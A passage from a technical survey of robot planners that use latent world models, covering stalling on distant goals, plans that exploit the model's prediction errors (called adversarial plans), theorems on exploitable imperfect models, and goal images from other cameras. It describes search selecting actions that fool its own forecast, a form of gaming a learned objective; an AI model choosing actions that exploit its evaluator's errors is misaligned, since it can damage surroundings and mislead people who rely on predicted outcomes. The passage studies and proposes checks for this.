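The Cube measure covers only the cube's position, so the arm could still have been moving. The Push-T criterion also required the pusher to stay nearly still, so in 80% of failures the agent had more or less stopped. That fits better with a planner trapped where every short move looks worse, as in the proof, than with one choosing among moves that look equally good. No failed run in Reacher met the criterion, and most in Two-Room didn't either, so a planner can fail to make real progress while the agent keeps moving.

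The behaviour also depends on the planner's settings. With the same models and goals, LeWM's own planner met the criterion in 43 of 108 failures on Cube, 34 of 119 on Push-T, and none in the other two tasks. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because LeWM's planner executes up to 25 actions per decision, so ten decisions cover a much longer period. On Cube they cover the whole run, so in the other 65 Cube failures the planner moved the cube by more than a centimetre but still didn't get it to the goal.

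The measure is also limited as a safeguard because it covers only the end of a run. Push-T runs could last 280 actions, and a pusher that stayed still for the last 50 may have moved the block anywhere before that.

### How engineers are removing the limit

For a developer, stalling is a fault, and several groups found ways to reduce it in 2026. The most direct is to plan further ahead. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave their planner an image of the completed task and lengthened the rollout from 5 to 30 control steps, success rose from 30% to 52%. With the longer rollout but the same total computation, which meant fewer candidates, it rose to 47%. Subgoals from an expert's run, each five steps ahead, raised success to 76% without a longer rollout, but they are available only if an expert has already done the task.

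Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, had a second world model produce the subgoals. Their planner, HWM, works in two stages:

1. A high-level model predicts the results of "macro-actions", which are short codes that each summarize a sequence of ordinary actions. CEM searches for the macro-actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal image.
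2. The first predicted embedding along this high-level plan becomes the target for the ordinary planner, which searches for gripper movements that reach it.

Both levels replan after every action. For the robot arm, the high-level model was trained on segments of up to 4 seconds, and each macro-action had only four numbers. The high-level search is therefore much smaller than a search over every movement in the same period.

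Zhang and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm, with a single goal image per task. V-JEPA 2-AC without the hierarchy failed every pick-and-place trial, although it planned six steps ahead. With the hierarchy, it succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with a cup and 60% of 50 trials with a box. The hierarchy also raised success at opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%. When people supplied an image of the grasp as an intermediate goal, the planner without the hierarchy succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The low-level model could already predict the necessary movements, so the planner had failed for lack of a suitable intermediate goal.

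HWM can also produce subgoals that are out of reach. With longer macro-action codes, the high-level plans were usually valid, but some subgoals were too hard for the low-level planner to reach. Codes of four numbers worked best because they biased the search towards subgoals that the arm could approach directly.

Liu and colleagues took their targets from recordings instead, as Graph Anchors does. Their method, Anchored Planning, looks for a recorded segment that starts like the current image and ends like the goal image, then plans toward the frame five actions after the segment's start. It trains no new network. Average success over four tasks rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. On every task, two rounds of CEM with the nearer target did better than thirty rounds with the final goal.

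In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on successful Push-T demonstrations to predict the next subgoal from the current state, so the planner needs no goal image. On tasks 75 steps long, LeWM succeeded in 3.5% of episodes and the new planner in 91.8%. From random starting positions, the rates were 0% and 82.4%.

Another approach keeps the final goal but changes the score. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang scored each plan at the point where the agent would replan, instead of at the plan's end, which repaired performance on Push-T and in the two-room environment. This wasn't enough in a navigation task where the direct route was misleading. The best single-number cost reached 26.5% on that task, while waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by contrast,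 a learned estimate of the remaining time nearly solved the standard two-room task with goals 25 steps ahead, using any of several search methods.

### Whether stalling works as a safeguard

Some evidence suggests that stalling works as a safeguard. No cube was moving at the end of any of the 119 failed Cube runs, and the pusher had stopped in most failed Push-T runs. If an arm with an impossible goal behaved the same way, the user might lose only a few minutes. A planner that can't distinguish good plans from bad ones is also unlikely to carry out a long, precise and destructive plan.

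Stalling is an unintended effect of planning toward a target that is too far away for the rollout, and it can disappear when an engineer changes the search or the replanning interval. Developers have a strong reason to adopt the methods that remove it, because those methods also make robots much more useful on ordinary tasks. Raising success on the Franka arm from 0% to 70% required a second world model, but no new kind of robot or hand-made subgoals. A single software update could therefore invalidate a safety case that relied on the old planner's stalling.

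The experiments used goals that the agent could reach. FF-JEPA used no goal images, but its task could still be completed. The causes of stalling carry over to infeasible goals because the planner never checks whether a goal is feasible. If an impossible goal is as far away in embedding space as a distant possible one, short plans towards it will get similar scores, as they do for the possible one. The success and stalling rates don't carry over because they depend on the tasks and on where the goals were.

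An infeasible goal can be close to the current scene. An image of a whole egg on the counter, for example, may differ from it in only a few patches. In the mug example, throwing scored far better than doing nothing, so the planner would have acted without stalling first. Stalling protects least when one or two moves can produce something that closely resembles the impossible image, and more when the whole scene differs from the goal and no short plan makes much progress.

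None of these teams reports testing its improved planner on an impossible final goal. Anchored Planning, as published, would still pick the closest recorded segment, because it has no limit on how poor the match may be. It also needs the number of actions to the goal, which doesn't exist for an infeasible goal. Its targets would at least be scenes from recorded behaviour, which may keep it from unusual actions such as throwing. HWM similarly limits each number in a macro-action to the middle 96% of recent training values. Neither restriction accounts for damage, and a short push well within the range of recorded actions can still cause damage in a crowded kitchen.

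The failures of FF-JEPA come closest to a test with unreachable targets. In a common type of failure, the subgoal looked correct but the agent drifted away from it. In Masip and colleagues' example, the agent left the permitted area and never recovered. They suspect that the subgoal was too far from the agent's current position. Other failures seemed to happen when the network generated a subgoal image with no agent in it, which is impossible in this environment. Masip and colleagues don't report how often these failures occurred or describe the agent's movements in detail, but their example shows that a planner with an unsuitable target doesn't always come to rest.

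A designer could make the arm rest by, for example, having it send no movement unless the best plan's predicted cost is clearly lower than that of staying still. When the costs are equal, the arm would then stay still instead of moving arbitrarily. But the arm, like the agent on the curve, would also give up on reachable goals that require a detour, and the rule would still let it throw the mug.

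## Tests that execute the plan and compare it with the prediction

A planner can fail even when its world model predicts that the plan will reach the goal. This failure can't be detected from the prediction alone, so researchers execute the plan in a simulator and compare its true cost with the predicted cost. Several teams that did this in 2025 and 2026 found that a longer search can keep lowering the predicted cost while the executed plan gets no better, or even gets worse. This matters for infeasible goals because any prediction that a plan will reach one is wrong.

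The comparison misses failures that occur when the planner's forecasts are accurate, because the two costs then agree. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found such failures in the two-room environment.

### Why search favours plans that the model underestimates

Let $c(a)$ be the true cost of plan $a$, and let $e(a)$ be the amount by which the model underestimates it. The predicted cost is then

$$\hat c(a) = c(a) - e(a)$$

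A plan may have a short predicted distance to the goal because it really ends near the goal, or only because the prediction is too favourable. A search that keeps the plans with the shortest predicted distances selects both kinds, even if the model's errors average zero. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose, for illustration, that all plans have the same true cost and that the model's errors are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. With 300 candidates, the model underestimates the cost of the apparent winner by about $2.9\sigma$ on average. With 9,000 candidates, as many as CEM examines in 30 rounds of 300, the average underestimate is about $3.8\sigma$. Real candidates aren't independent, because each round samples near the previous winners, so the exact numbers don't apply in practice.

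If the true costs also vary, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, part of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, the expected share is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

CEM starts with very different candidates, so $\tau$ is large and most of the advantage is real. By the later rounds the candidates resemble each other and $\tau$ is small. The search then selects mostly for error, unless the errors shrink just as fast.

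Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this share on Wall, DINO-WM's environment of two rooms joined by a door. They executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and true costs. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs in round 10, but only 44% did in round 20.

### Plans that succeed early in the search and fail later

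Tian and colleagues compare planning with altering an image to fool a classifier. A program can adjust a mosaic of colour blocks until a classifier is 99% confident that it shows a tabby cat, even though it still looks like a mosaic. They call a plan "adversarial" if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't when executed, and "genuine" if it does.

The test needs no training or changes to the planner. It runs the search once on each problem and, after every round, executes the current plan in the simulator from the same starting state. The test used the released DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems, and the released LeWM on 200 problems each in Cube and the two-room environment. CEM ran for 30 rounds with 300 candidates and 30 elites, and each plan contained 25 actions.

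In the Wall environment, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30. Extending the search to 60 rounds lowered the rate to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard search, while the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended on the wrong side of the wall. The decline in success rate was much smaller in the other two environments, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% in the two-room environment.

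The adversarial rate measures this loss. Among problems solved after at least one round of the search, it is the share that the final plan fails to solve. Tian and colleagues compared a failing final plan with an earlier successful one in 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost in all of them.

They applied the test to thirteen combinations of model, task and search method. JEPA-WM is the model that Terver and colleagues released. MPPI is a search method that averages candidates with weights based on their predicted cost, instead of keeping a fixed number of elites. The last column shows the effect of a repair called the round-trip check.

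| Model and task | Search | Adversarial rate | Success of final plan | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
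| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, Two-Room | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, Two-Room | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Seven of the thirteen lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

Replanning hides many of these false predictions. DINO-WM's usual procedure on Wall stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse, and gives the agent another attempt. Under this procedure, CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan. Success rates for whole episodes may therefore not show how often a single search ends in a false prediction.

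### Warning signs in the forecast, and limits on actions

One safeguard is to reject plans whose predicted outcome looks unusual. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had solved at some point, measuring how well various scores separated later plans that still worked from those that failed. On their measure, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. On Wall, the predicted outcomes of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as a real frame is, as were 95% of those on Cube. The search had selected those plans because their predicted outcomes resembled the goal, which was an ordinary frame.

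Clipping every sampled action to the range in the training data helped on Wall but not on Cube. On Wall, it lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success to 52%. On Cube, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell slightly. Only 3% of the planned actions on Cube were outside the range before clipping, so the failing plans mostly combined actions within the range into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. A cap on each movement, like the one in V-JEPA 2-AC, can't exclude such sequences.

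### Reading the actions back from the predicted states

The round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions agree with the states the model predicts for them. Tian and colleagues train a small network $g$ on recorded data to estimate the movement between two successive embeddings. During planning, they apply $g$ to the predicted embeddings $\hat z_t$ and compare its estimate with the planned actions. If a plan calls for a large movement but the predicted states show a small one, the forecast is faulty.

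These models predict one embedding for every block of five actions. Many different blocks connect the same two states, just as several short walks can end at the same spot, so the two embeddings can't reveal the individual actions. They do reveal the sum. In the two-room environment, a network predicted the sum almost perfectly but predicted the individual actions no better than always guessing their average. The check therefore compares sums. If $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$ and the plan has $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

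$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\rVert^2$$

and the planner minimizes

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round, which puts the cost and the mismatch on the same scale, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

The check raised success in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, and five of the gains were statistically significant. For CEM on Wall, it cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10% and added 0.2% to planning time. With replanning, it raised success on Cube from 70% to 81% but made almost no difference on Wall. It brought no significant gain where the adversarial rate was low, and success for JEPA-WM on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend running the execution test first, on about 50 problems,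 and leaving the planner unchanged if it passes.

Reading actions back comes from an earlier method called ACID, by Seo, Kim and Kwak, which compares individual actions instead of sums. Tian and colleagues' version of ACID raised success on Wall from 39% to 64% without replanning, but lowered it from 88% to 76% with replanning. They also tried penalizing plans on which five separately trained predictors disagreed, which gave 61%. Stopping the search at its best round gave 56%, and tripling the number of candidates gave 45%.

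### Mislabelled positions in the Wall data

The failures on Wall come from an inconsistency in the released recordings, where an action of one unit moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored position readings. The model learned both rates and underestimates by half how far an action changes the agent's position. The adversarial plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

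Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate of CEM's final plan from 39% to 82% and reduced its adversarial rate to 5%. The same amount of extra training on the original labels barely helped. On a set of 50 problems, the success rate was 42% with the original labels and 84% with the corrected ones. The study's most dramatic result therefore comes from a labelling error in one dataset, and it would be a mistake to take 52% as typical of world models.

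The error is still instructive because it did not show up in the model's ordinary validation score, and recordings from real robots can contain similar errors, such as those from a miscalibrated position sensor. Tian and colleagues found a cause only for the Wall failures, so LeWM's adversarial rates of 47% on Reacher and 16% on Cube remain unexplained.

### What the test can measure when the goal is infeasible

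All of these problems came from the standard evaluations, where the agent can reach the goal. What follows for infeasible goals is inference.

The adversarial rate has no value for an infeasible goal. No round ever solves the problem, so the rate is zero divided by zero, even for a planner that predicts arrival every time. The difference between true and predicted cost is still measurable:

$$\Delta(a) = c(a) - \hat c(a)$$

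*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) calls this the model-simulator gap. *PhyLatent* (2026) compares the same two costs in three failed Cube runs by restoring the simulator to the moment of a decision and executing the candidates from there.

With an infeasible goal, every available plan has a true cost of at least the residual distance $\rho$, so

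$$\Delta(a) \;\geq\; \rho - \hat c(a)$$

(If the planner uses squared distances, $\rho^2$ replaces $\rho$.) In a confident failure, the planner predicts arrival, so its predicted cost is near zero and wrong by at least $\rho$. If the predicted cost of the best plan instead stays near $\rho$, the gap is small and the prediction is correct. The robot could then use a threshold on predicted cost to decide when to give up, but that threshold would miss a confident failure.

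Which of the two happens probably depends on how ordinary the goal looks. On Wall and Cube, the predicted outcomes of failing plans resembled real frames. If someone bricks up the door between two rooms, an image of the agent in the far room still looks like hundreds of frames in the training data, and the predictor can easily produce a similar one. The same may be true of the whole egg on the counter. A mug floating in mid-air resembles no recorded outcome, so the predicted cost is more likely to stay high. If so, confident failure is most likely with goals that were once possible or are possible in a slightly different scene. These are also the infeasible goals that a user is most likely to supply by accident.

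An infeasible goal also makes it easier for an adversarial plan to have the lowest predicted cost. When the goal is reachable, some plan has a true cost near zero, and a reasonably good model predicts a low cost for it too. When the goal is out of reach, the best plan with an accurate forecast has a predicted cost of about $\rho$, and any plan whose cost the model underestimates by enough ranks above it. If all plans end about equally far from the goal, $\tau$ is small and the search selects for prediction error from the first round.

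Rather than stall, a planner with an infeasible goal might carry out a plan that exploits the model's error, observe that it hasn't reached the goal, and search for another. On Wall, such plans used oversized actions, and in one Cube example the final plan dropped the cube far from its target. Replanning helps with a reachable goal because a later plan may succeed, but no plan can succeed if the goal is infeasible.

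A researcher could easily test this by running a planner on Wall problems it can solve, both with the door open and with it closed in the simulator, and recording the predicted and true costs after every round. No such experiment seems to have been published.

A robot can measure the gap without extra work once it has finished a plan. V-JEPA 2-AC could compare the two costs after every move, and LeWM after every 25 steps. The robot could stop after several predictions that it would reach the goal had turned out wrong. It would sometimes give up on feasible goals because its model was poor, and the first few plans could do damage before it stopped.

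### A proof that imperfect models are exploitable

A better model would make false predictions rarer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a model could be good enough to rule them out. It works with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states and actions. Let $\mathcal T$ be the real dynamics, $\mathcal T'$ the world model, and $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ the discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under $\mathcal T$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

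$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

In other words, $\pi$ is really the better policy but the model ranks $\pi'$ higher.

The main theorem is that this happens for every pair of dynamics and model where neither gives all policies the same value and the two don't rank all policies in the same order. The set of policies must also contain some policy and all small variations of its action probabilities.

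The proof uses small changes to those probabilities. At each policy, one direction of change improves performance fastest under the real dynamics, and one improves it fastest under the model. If the two directions differ anywhere in the set, some small change makes the policy better in reality and worse under the model, or the reverse, and the policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the model must rank all policies correctly, which the conditions exclude. The theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

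The result guarantees only that some wrongly ranked pair exists, perhaps with a tiny difference in value. It doesn't show that a planner will find the pair. Tian and colleagues tested this experimentally and found adversarial rates ranging from 0% in PointMaze to 68% on Wall.

A second theorem ignores small errors. It counts a pair of policies only if both the real difference and the opposite predicted difference exceed $\varepsilon$. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state, which is 0 for a perfect model and at most 1. No such pair exists as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, is at most

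$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest reward available in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps for a model with $\delta = 0.01$ and about 4 for one with $\delta = 0.1$. The bound describes the worst case. In two small examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bound allowed about 8.8 and 8.5.

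The safe horizon gives almost no protection to the planners considered here. V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWM predict a single embedding, not probabilities. If a model predicts one outcome with certainty and a slightly different one occurs, the total variation distance is 1, however small the difference, and the safe horizon is only $1+\varepsilon$. The theory also assumes that rewards depend on the current state and action, so model errors can't affect a policy that considers only immediate reward. A latent-distance planner scores predicted frames, so a model error can make it choose a worse action even with a horizon of one.

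The definition of exploitability has a gap when the goal is infeasible. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, every policy has a true value of 0. There is then no true preference between policies for the model to reverse, so the model isn't exploitable, even if it confidently predicts that some policy will succeed. If the reward is instead the negative distance to the goal, policies normally still differ in true value, and the theorem applies.

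### Whether the remedies make a planner stop

Researchers have proposed several ways to narrow the gap between predicted and true cost, all aimed at raising success on goals the agent can reach. A robot with an infeasible goal would instead need to recognize that no plan is good enough, then do nothing or ask for help.

One approach is to retrain the model. Agrawal and colleagues worked with planners that adjust actions along the gradient of the predicted cost, which is faster than sampling. On PointMaze with DINO-WM, such a planner lowered the predicted cost without lowering the true cost, while CEM showed almost no gap between the two. The CEM result agrees with the 0% adversarial rate that Tian and colleagues found for CEM in the same environment, but Tian and colleagues' results on Wall show that CEM isn't always this robust.

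The most natural fix is online retraining, which executes the planner's own plans in the simulator and adds the real outcomes to the training data. It didn't narrow the gap. On Push-T and Wall it left success unchanged at 76% and 80%, and on PointMaze it raised success from 68% to 88%. A different method, adversarial retraining, worked much better and needs no simulator. It takes a recorded embedding $z$, action $a$ and next embedding $z'$, finds the small changes to $z$ and $a$ that most increase the error of the predictor $f$, and trains $f$ to predict $z'$ anyway:

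$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \lVert f(z+\delta_z,\; a+\delta_a) - z'\rVert^2\Big]$$

With this training, gradient planning succeeded 92% of the time on Push-T, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze. The training makes predictions change less abruptly when actions change, which leaves fewer spurious low points for a search to find. It doesn't include the real outcomes of the altered actions. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) uses a related method that trains the predictor to compare recorded actions with alternatives, and also reduced the true cost of executed plans.

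Retraining does not tell the planner when to stop, but it could make a stopping threshold reliable if the predicted cost of an infeasible goal stayed close to the residual distance. Online retraining might do this best if the practice goals included infeasible ones, because the model would then be trained on what happens when the planner attempts them. Agrawal and colleagues took their practice goals from recorded trajectories.

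The round-trip check and ACID change the ranking of plans without changing the model. With an infeasible goal, the check would probably favour plans with more accurate forecasts, and the predicted cost might then rise enough for a threshold to detect. But the penalty only compares candidates within one round, so if all of them are false, the planner still executes the one with the lowest combined score. The penalty also has to outweigh the false plan's predicted advantage, which can be as large as $\rho$ when the goal is infeasible.

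Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, try to keep the search closer to recorded behaviour. In one Push-T example, CEM found actions with a lower predicted cost under LeWM than the expert's own (4.40 against 4.75), but its largest action was 2.3 times the expert's largest. Their planner, LEAP, starts from actions suggested by a network trained on recordings, refines them by gradient, and clips them to the permitted range. It also decodes the predicted final embeddings into quantities such as positions, and adds a penalty if these differ from the goal's.

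LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials across four tasks, compared with 77.5% for LeWM with CEM. In a separate comparison with 50 trials per task, LEAP reached 91.0% without the decoded penalty and 96.5% with it, so most of the improvement came from the other changes. Pham and Bera state that neither the penalty nor the clipping certifies that a plan stays near the data. The decoder also takes the predicted embedding as input, so if the model wrongly predicts that the agent passes through a wall, the decoder will output a position on the far side.

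LEAP rejects plans only when no candidate has a finite cost, which catches numerical breakdowns but not infeasible goals. LEAP also needs a numerical description of the goal, which could be more useful for catching infeasible goals. If the user has to supply the mug's target coordinates, ordinary software can check before planning begins whether the arm can reach that far.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of search instead. The researchers tested a planner with three levels and gradient search on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. At 720 moments in its runs, they reset the simulator and executed the plans. The first ten gradient steps reduced the true error from 25.3 to 23.0, but by 90 steps it had risen to 23.4. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

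The model then ranked eight plans at each of 300 moments. When the plans were the winners of eight long gradient searches, the model picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance. When they came from a network trained to propose actions for a given goal, it picked the best one 22% of the time, and the average gap was 1.2 instead of 17.4. The model was therefore more useful for comparing proposals than for optimizing them. CriticJEPA generates proposals, sometimes refines them for a few steps, and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. On the maze tasks, it succeeded in 78.7% of episodes without refinement and 89.1% with five steps, compared with 67.6% for the original planner.

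Without refinement, this method limits the probability of harm much as a quantilizer does. If the proposal network produces a harmful movement with probability $p$, the best of 100 proposals is harmful with probability at most $100p$, however wrong the model is. Refinement removes this guarantee because it can change the actions, although a penalty discourages large changes.

CriticJEPA cannot reject all the proposals. Because its gap is small, a cost threshold would be more informative than it is after a long search, but only if the gap stays small for infeasible goals. Liu and colleagues trained the proposal network on pairs of a recorded starting state and a state the agent later reached. Every training goal was therefore attainable, and the training doesn't determine what the network proposes for unattainable goals. A learned estimate of reachability, such as the one in *Predictive but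 Not Plannable* (2026), addresses more directly whether a goal can be reached, but that planner also uses its estimate to adjust the cost of plans, not to decide whether to act.

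## Robot trials with goal images from another camera or another body

Some goal images are unreachable only because of how they were taken. The earlier phone photograph of a cup on its coaster, for example, was taken from across the table and shows a hand on the handle. The robot can put the cup on the coaster, but its fixed camera will still show a different view, with a gripper instead of a hand, so some latent distance remains. The planner's score doesn't distinguish this distance from unfinished work, so the planner may give up progress on the task to reduce it.

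### When an unremovable difference changes the plan

A short calculation shows when such a mismatch matters. Let $z^*$ be the embedding that the robot's own camera would produce with the cup in place. Write the photograph's embedding as $z_g = z^* + b$, where $b$ is the shift caused by the other viewpoint and the hand. For a planner that uses the squared distance, such as DINO-WM, a state with embedding $z$ has the cost

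$$\lVert z - z_g\rVert^2 = \lVert z - z^*\rVert^2 - 2\,(z - z^*)\cdot b + \lVert b\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The middle term affects the ranking by lowering the cost of states that differ from the finished one in the direction of $b$.

Suppose that $b$ has a length of 10, and that sliding the cup off its coaster changes the embedding by 4. The misplaced cup then scores better than the correctly placed one if $b$ has a component of more than 2 in the direction of that change. Because DINO-WM's embedding has about 75,000 numbers, a shift in a random direction would typically have a component of about 0.04, and almost never one above 2, so a new poster on the wall behind the table is probably harmless.

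A hand in place of the gripper in the goal image is more of a problem because it changes the same patches as the arm does, and the arm usually contributes far more to the distance than the object does. Another arm pose may resemble the hand better than a gripper on the cup's handle does, so the planner may choose that pose and leave the cup where it is.

A goal photograph taken from the opposite side of the table could also mislead the planner. The distance compares patches at the same position in each image, and left and right are swapped from the far side. A cup near the left edge of the table appears on the right, so the planner may get a better score for moving the cup to the wrong side. If the cup's position in the photograph falls just past the table's edge in the robot's own view, the closest available outcome could be a cup on the edge or on the floor. These are inferences from the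 cost function, and the robot trials below didn't test them.

### A camera position that makes the model misjudge directions

A badly placed robot camera causes a separate fault, even if the goal image comes from the same camera. V-JEPA 2-AC describes each action as a movement along axes fixed to the robot's base, and it must infer the directions of those axes from the camera image. Assran and colleagues note that the base is often outside the frame, which leaves the directions undefined. They tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well in all their experiments.

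They also measured the problem. They moved the camera around the table through angles from roughly 35° to 85°, where 0° is at the robot's base and 90° is to its left. At each position, the robot made 200 random horizontal movements. For each movement, the team treated the frame after it as the goal and computed which action V-JEPA 2-AC would choose to get there. They then collected the chosen actions in a matrix $A$ and the real ones in a matrix $B$, and found the 2 × 2 matrix $W$ that best converts one into the other:

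$$W^\star = \arg\min_W \lVert AW - B\rVert_2$$

The chosen actions were off by about 1.6 cm on average, for real movements of about 5 cm. $W^\star$ was roughly a rotation combined with a change of scale, though it stretched one direction about 1.5 times as much as another. The angle of rotation changed almost linearly with the camera's position. If rotation alone caused the average error, the angle would be about 18°.

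The residual distance in this test is zero because the robot's real movement produced the goal frame. The test therefore isolates the misjudged directions and does not show how the planner would handle a phone photograph.

Replanning can correct misjudged directions but not a mismatched goal image. If an arm tries to move straight to a target at distance $D$ but points $\theta$ off course, it ends $2D\sin(\theta/2)$ from the target. For 18° this is $0.31D$, so each move still closes about two thirds of the distance. Above 60°, each full-length move would take the arm farther away. In the reaching tests described earlier, misjudged directions only made the arm approach its target more slowly. They can still cause collisions, because a 13 cm movement, the most that V-JEPA 2-AC allows, ends 4 cm to the side if it points 18° off, enough to hit a glass beside the intended path.

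Assran and colleagues suggest a calibration that they didn't use in their experiments. The robot would make random movements, compute the rotation from them, and apply it to every later command. This wouldn't correct the uneven stretching. Someone would also have to clear the table first, because random movements can knock things over.

More varied training data alone didn't solve the problem. The team trained on the left-hand camera views in Droid. Adding the right-hand views without giving the model each camera's position made performance worse.

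Fixing one of these faults can also make the other worse. A user could remove the mismatch with the goal photograph by moving the robot's camera to where the phone was, but from there the model might get the directions of its own actions wrong.

### Matching several cameras view by view

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a family of larger successors to V-JEPA 2-AC, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 23 datasets from 12 robot platforms. RoboJEPA can use several cameras at once. Each camera has one of seven labels, such as "left exterior", "wrist" or "top-down", and the model learns a separate adjustment for each label. This gives it some of the information that V-JEPA 2-AC lacked when the team mixed left and right views. But the labels don't specify a camera's exact position, and the predictor receives no calibration data, so a left-hand camera at an unusual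 angle could still cause prediction errors.

The planner compares each predicted view with a goal image for the same view and adds up the results:

$$\sum_v w_v\,\lVert \hat z^{(v)}_{t+H} - z^{(v)}_g\rVert_1$$

Here $H$ is the rollout horizon, and $w_v$ is the weight of view $v$, which is zero if the view has no goal image. On the real Franka arm, the model received images from a left-hand camera and a wrist camera, but the planner scored only the left-hand view.

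Views from a wrist camera can be hard to match because the camera turns with the gripper. Zholus and colleagues found that even a small leftover rotation of the gripper misaligned the wrist view in their simulated kitchens, where both camera views counted towards the score. They wrote a controller that ends each movement only when both position and rotation are close to their targets. The planner for the real arm kept the gripper's orientation fixed, so it could not have matched a wrist image taken at a different tilt. With a weight of zero on the wrist view, that mismatch would not have affected the planner's choices.

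The weights don't help with the phone photograph, because it was taken from across the table and the formula needs a goal image from one of the robot's own cameras. If the photograph is the only goal image, giving it a weight of zero removes the goal entirely. Giving the wrist camera a weight of zero also means that damage visible only to that camera, such as a glass tipping over, no longer affects the score.

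### Goals given as coordinates

The user could avoid photographs altogether by stating where the object should go. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* tests this with planners that receive simulated laser scans instead of camera images. The goal is a short list of coordinates $c_g$, such as the cube's target position. A small network $m$ combines them with the current embedding $z_t$ to construct a goal embedding:

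$$z_g = m(c_g, z_t)$$

The team trained $m$ on pairs of moments from the same recording to predict the later moment's embedding from the earlier moment's embedding and the object's later coordinates. The current embedding comes from the robot's own sensor and supplies everything the coordinates don't specify, so the goal embedding doesn't contain another camera's viewpoint or a human hand.

Planning towards these constructed goals worked about as well as planning towards a real scan of the goal state. On Cube, where the coordinates don't describe the arm, the stronger of the two world models succeeded in 82% to 83% of episodes with constructed goals and 84% with real scans. Without the current embedding as an input, success fell to 72% for one version of $m$ and 79% for the other. In the other three tasks, the coordinates fully specified everything that could move, and leaving out the current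 embedding made little difference.

A constructed embedding may not exactly match any real scan, so these goals probably also have a small residual distance. The high success rates suggest that a small mismatch doesn't necessarily mislead the planner.

The method needs training data with recorded target positions. The planning tests used four simulated environments and a noise-free sensor. On a real robot, the coordinates would have to refer to the same axes as the sensor, so a calibration error would shift the goal. The network embeds any coordinates, including a point inside the table, so the planner still needs a feasibility check.

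### Embeddings that leave out the viewpoint or the body

A more ambitious solution is to train the encoder so that the viewpoint and the body hardly affect the embedding. Sermanet and colleagues took this approach in 2017 with time-contrastive networks, which learn from videos that several cameras record at the same time. If $x^1_t$ and $x^2_t$ are frames from two cameras at moment $t$, and $t'$ is a different moment, training aims for

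$$\lVert E(x^1_t) - E(x^2_t)\rVert^2 + \alpha < \lVert E(x^1_t) - E(x^1_{t'})\rVert^2$$

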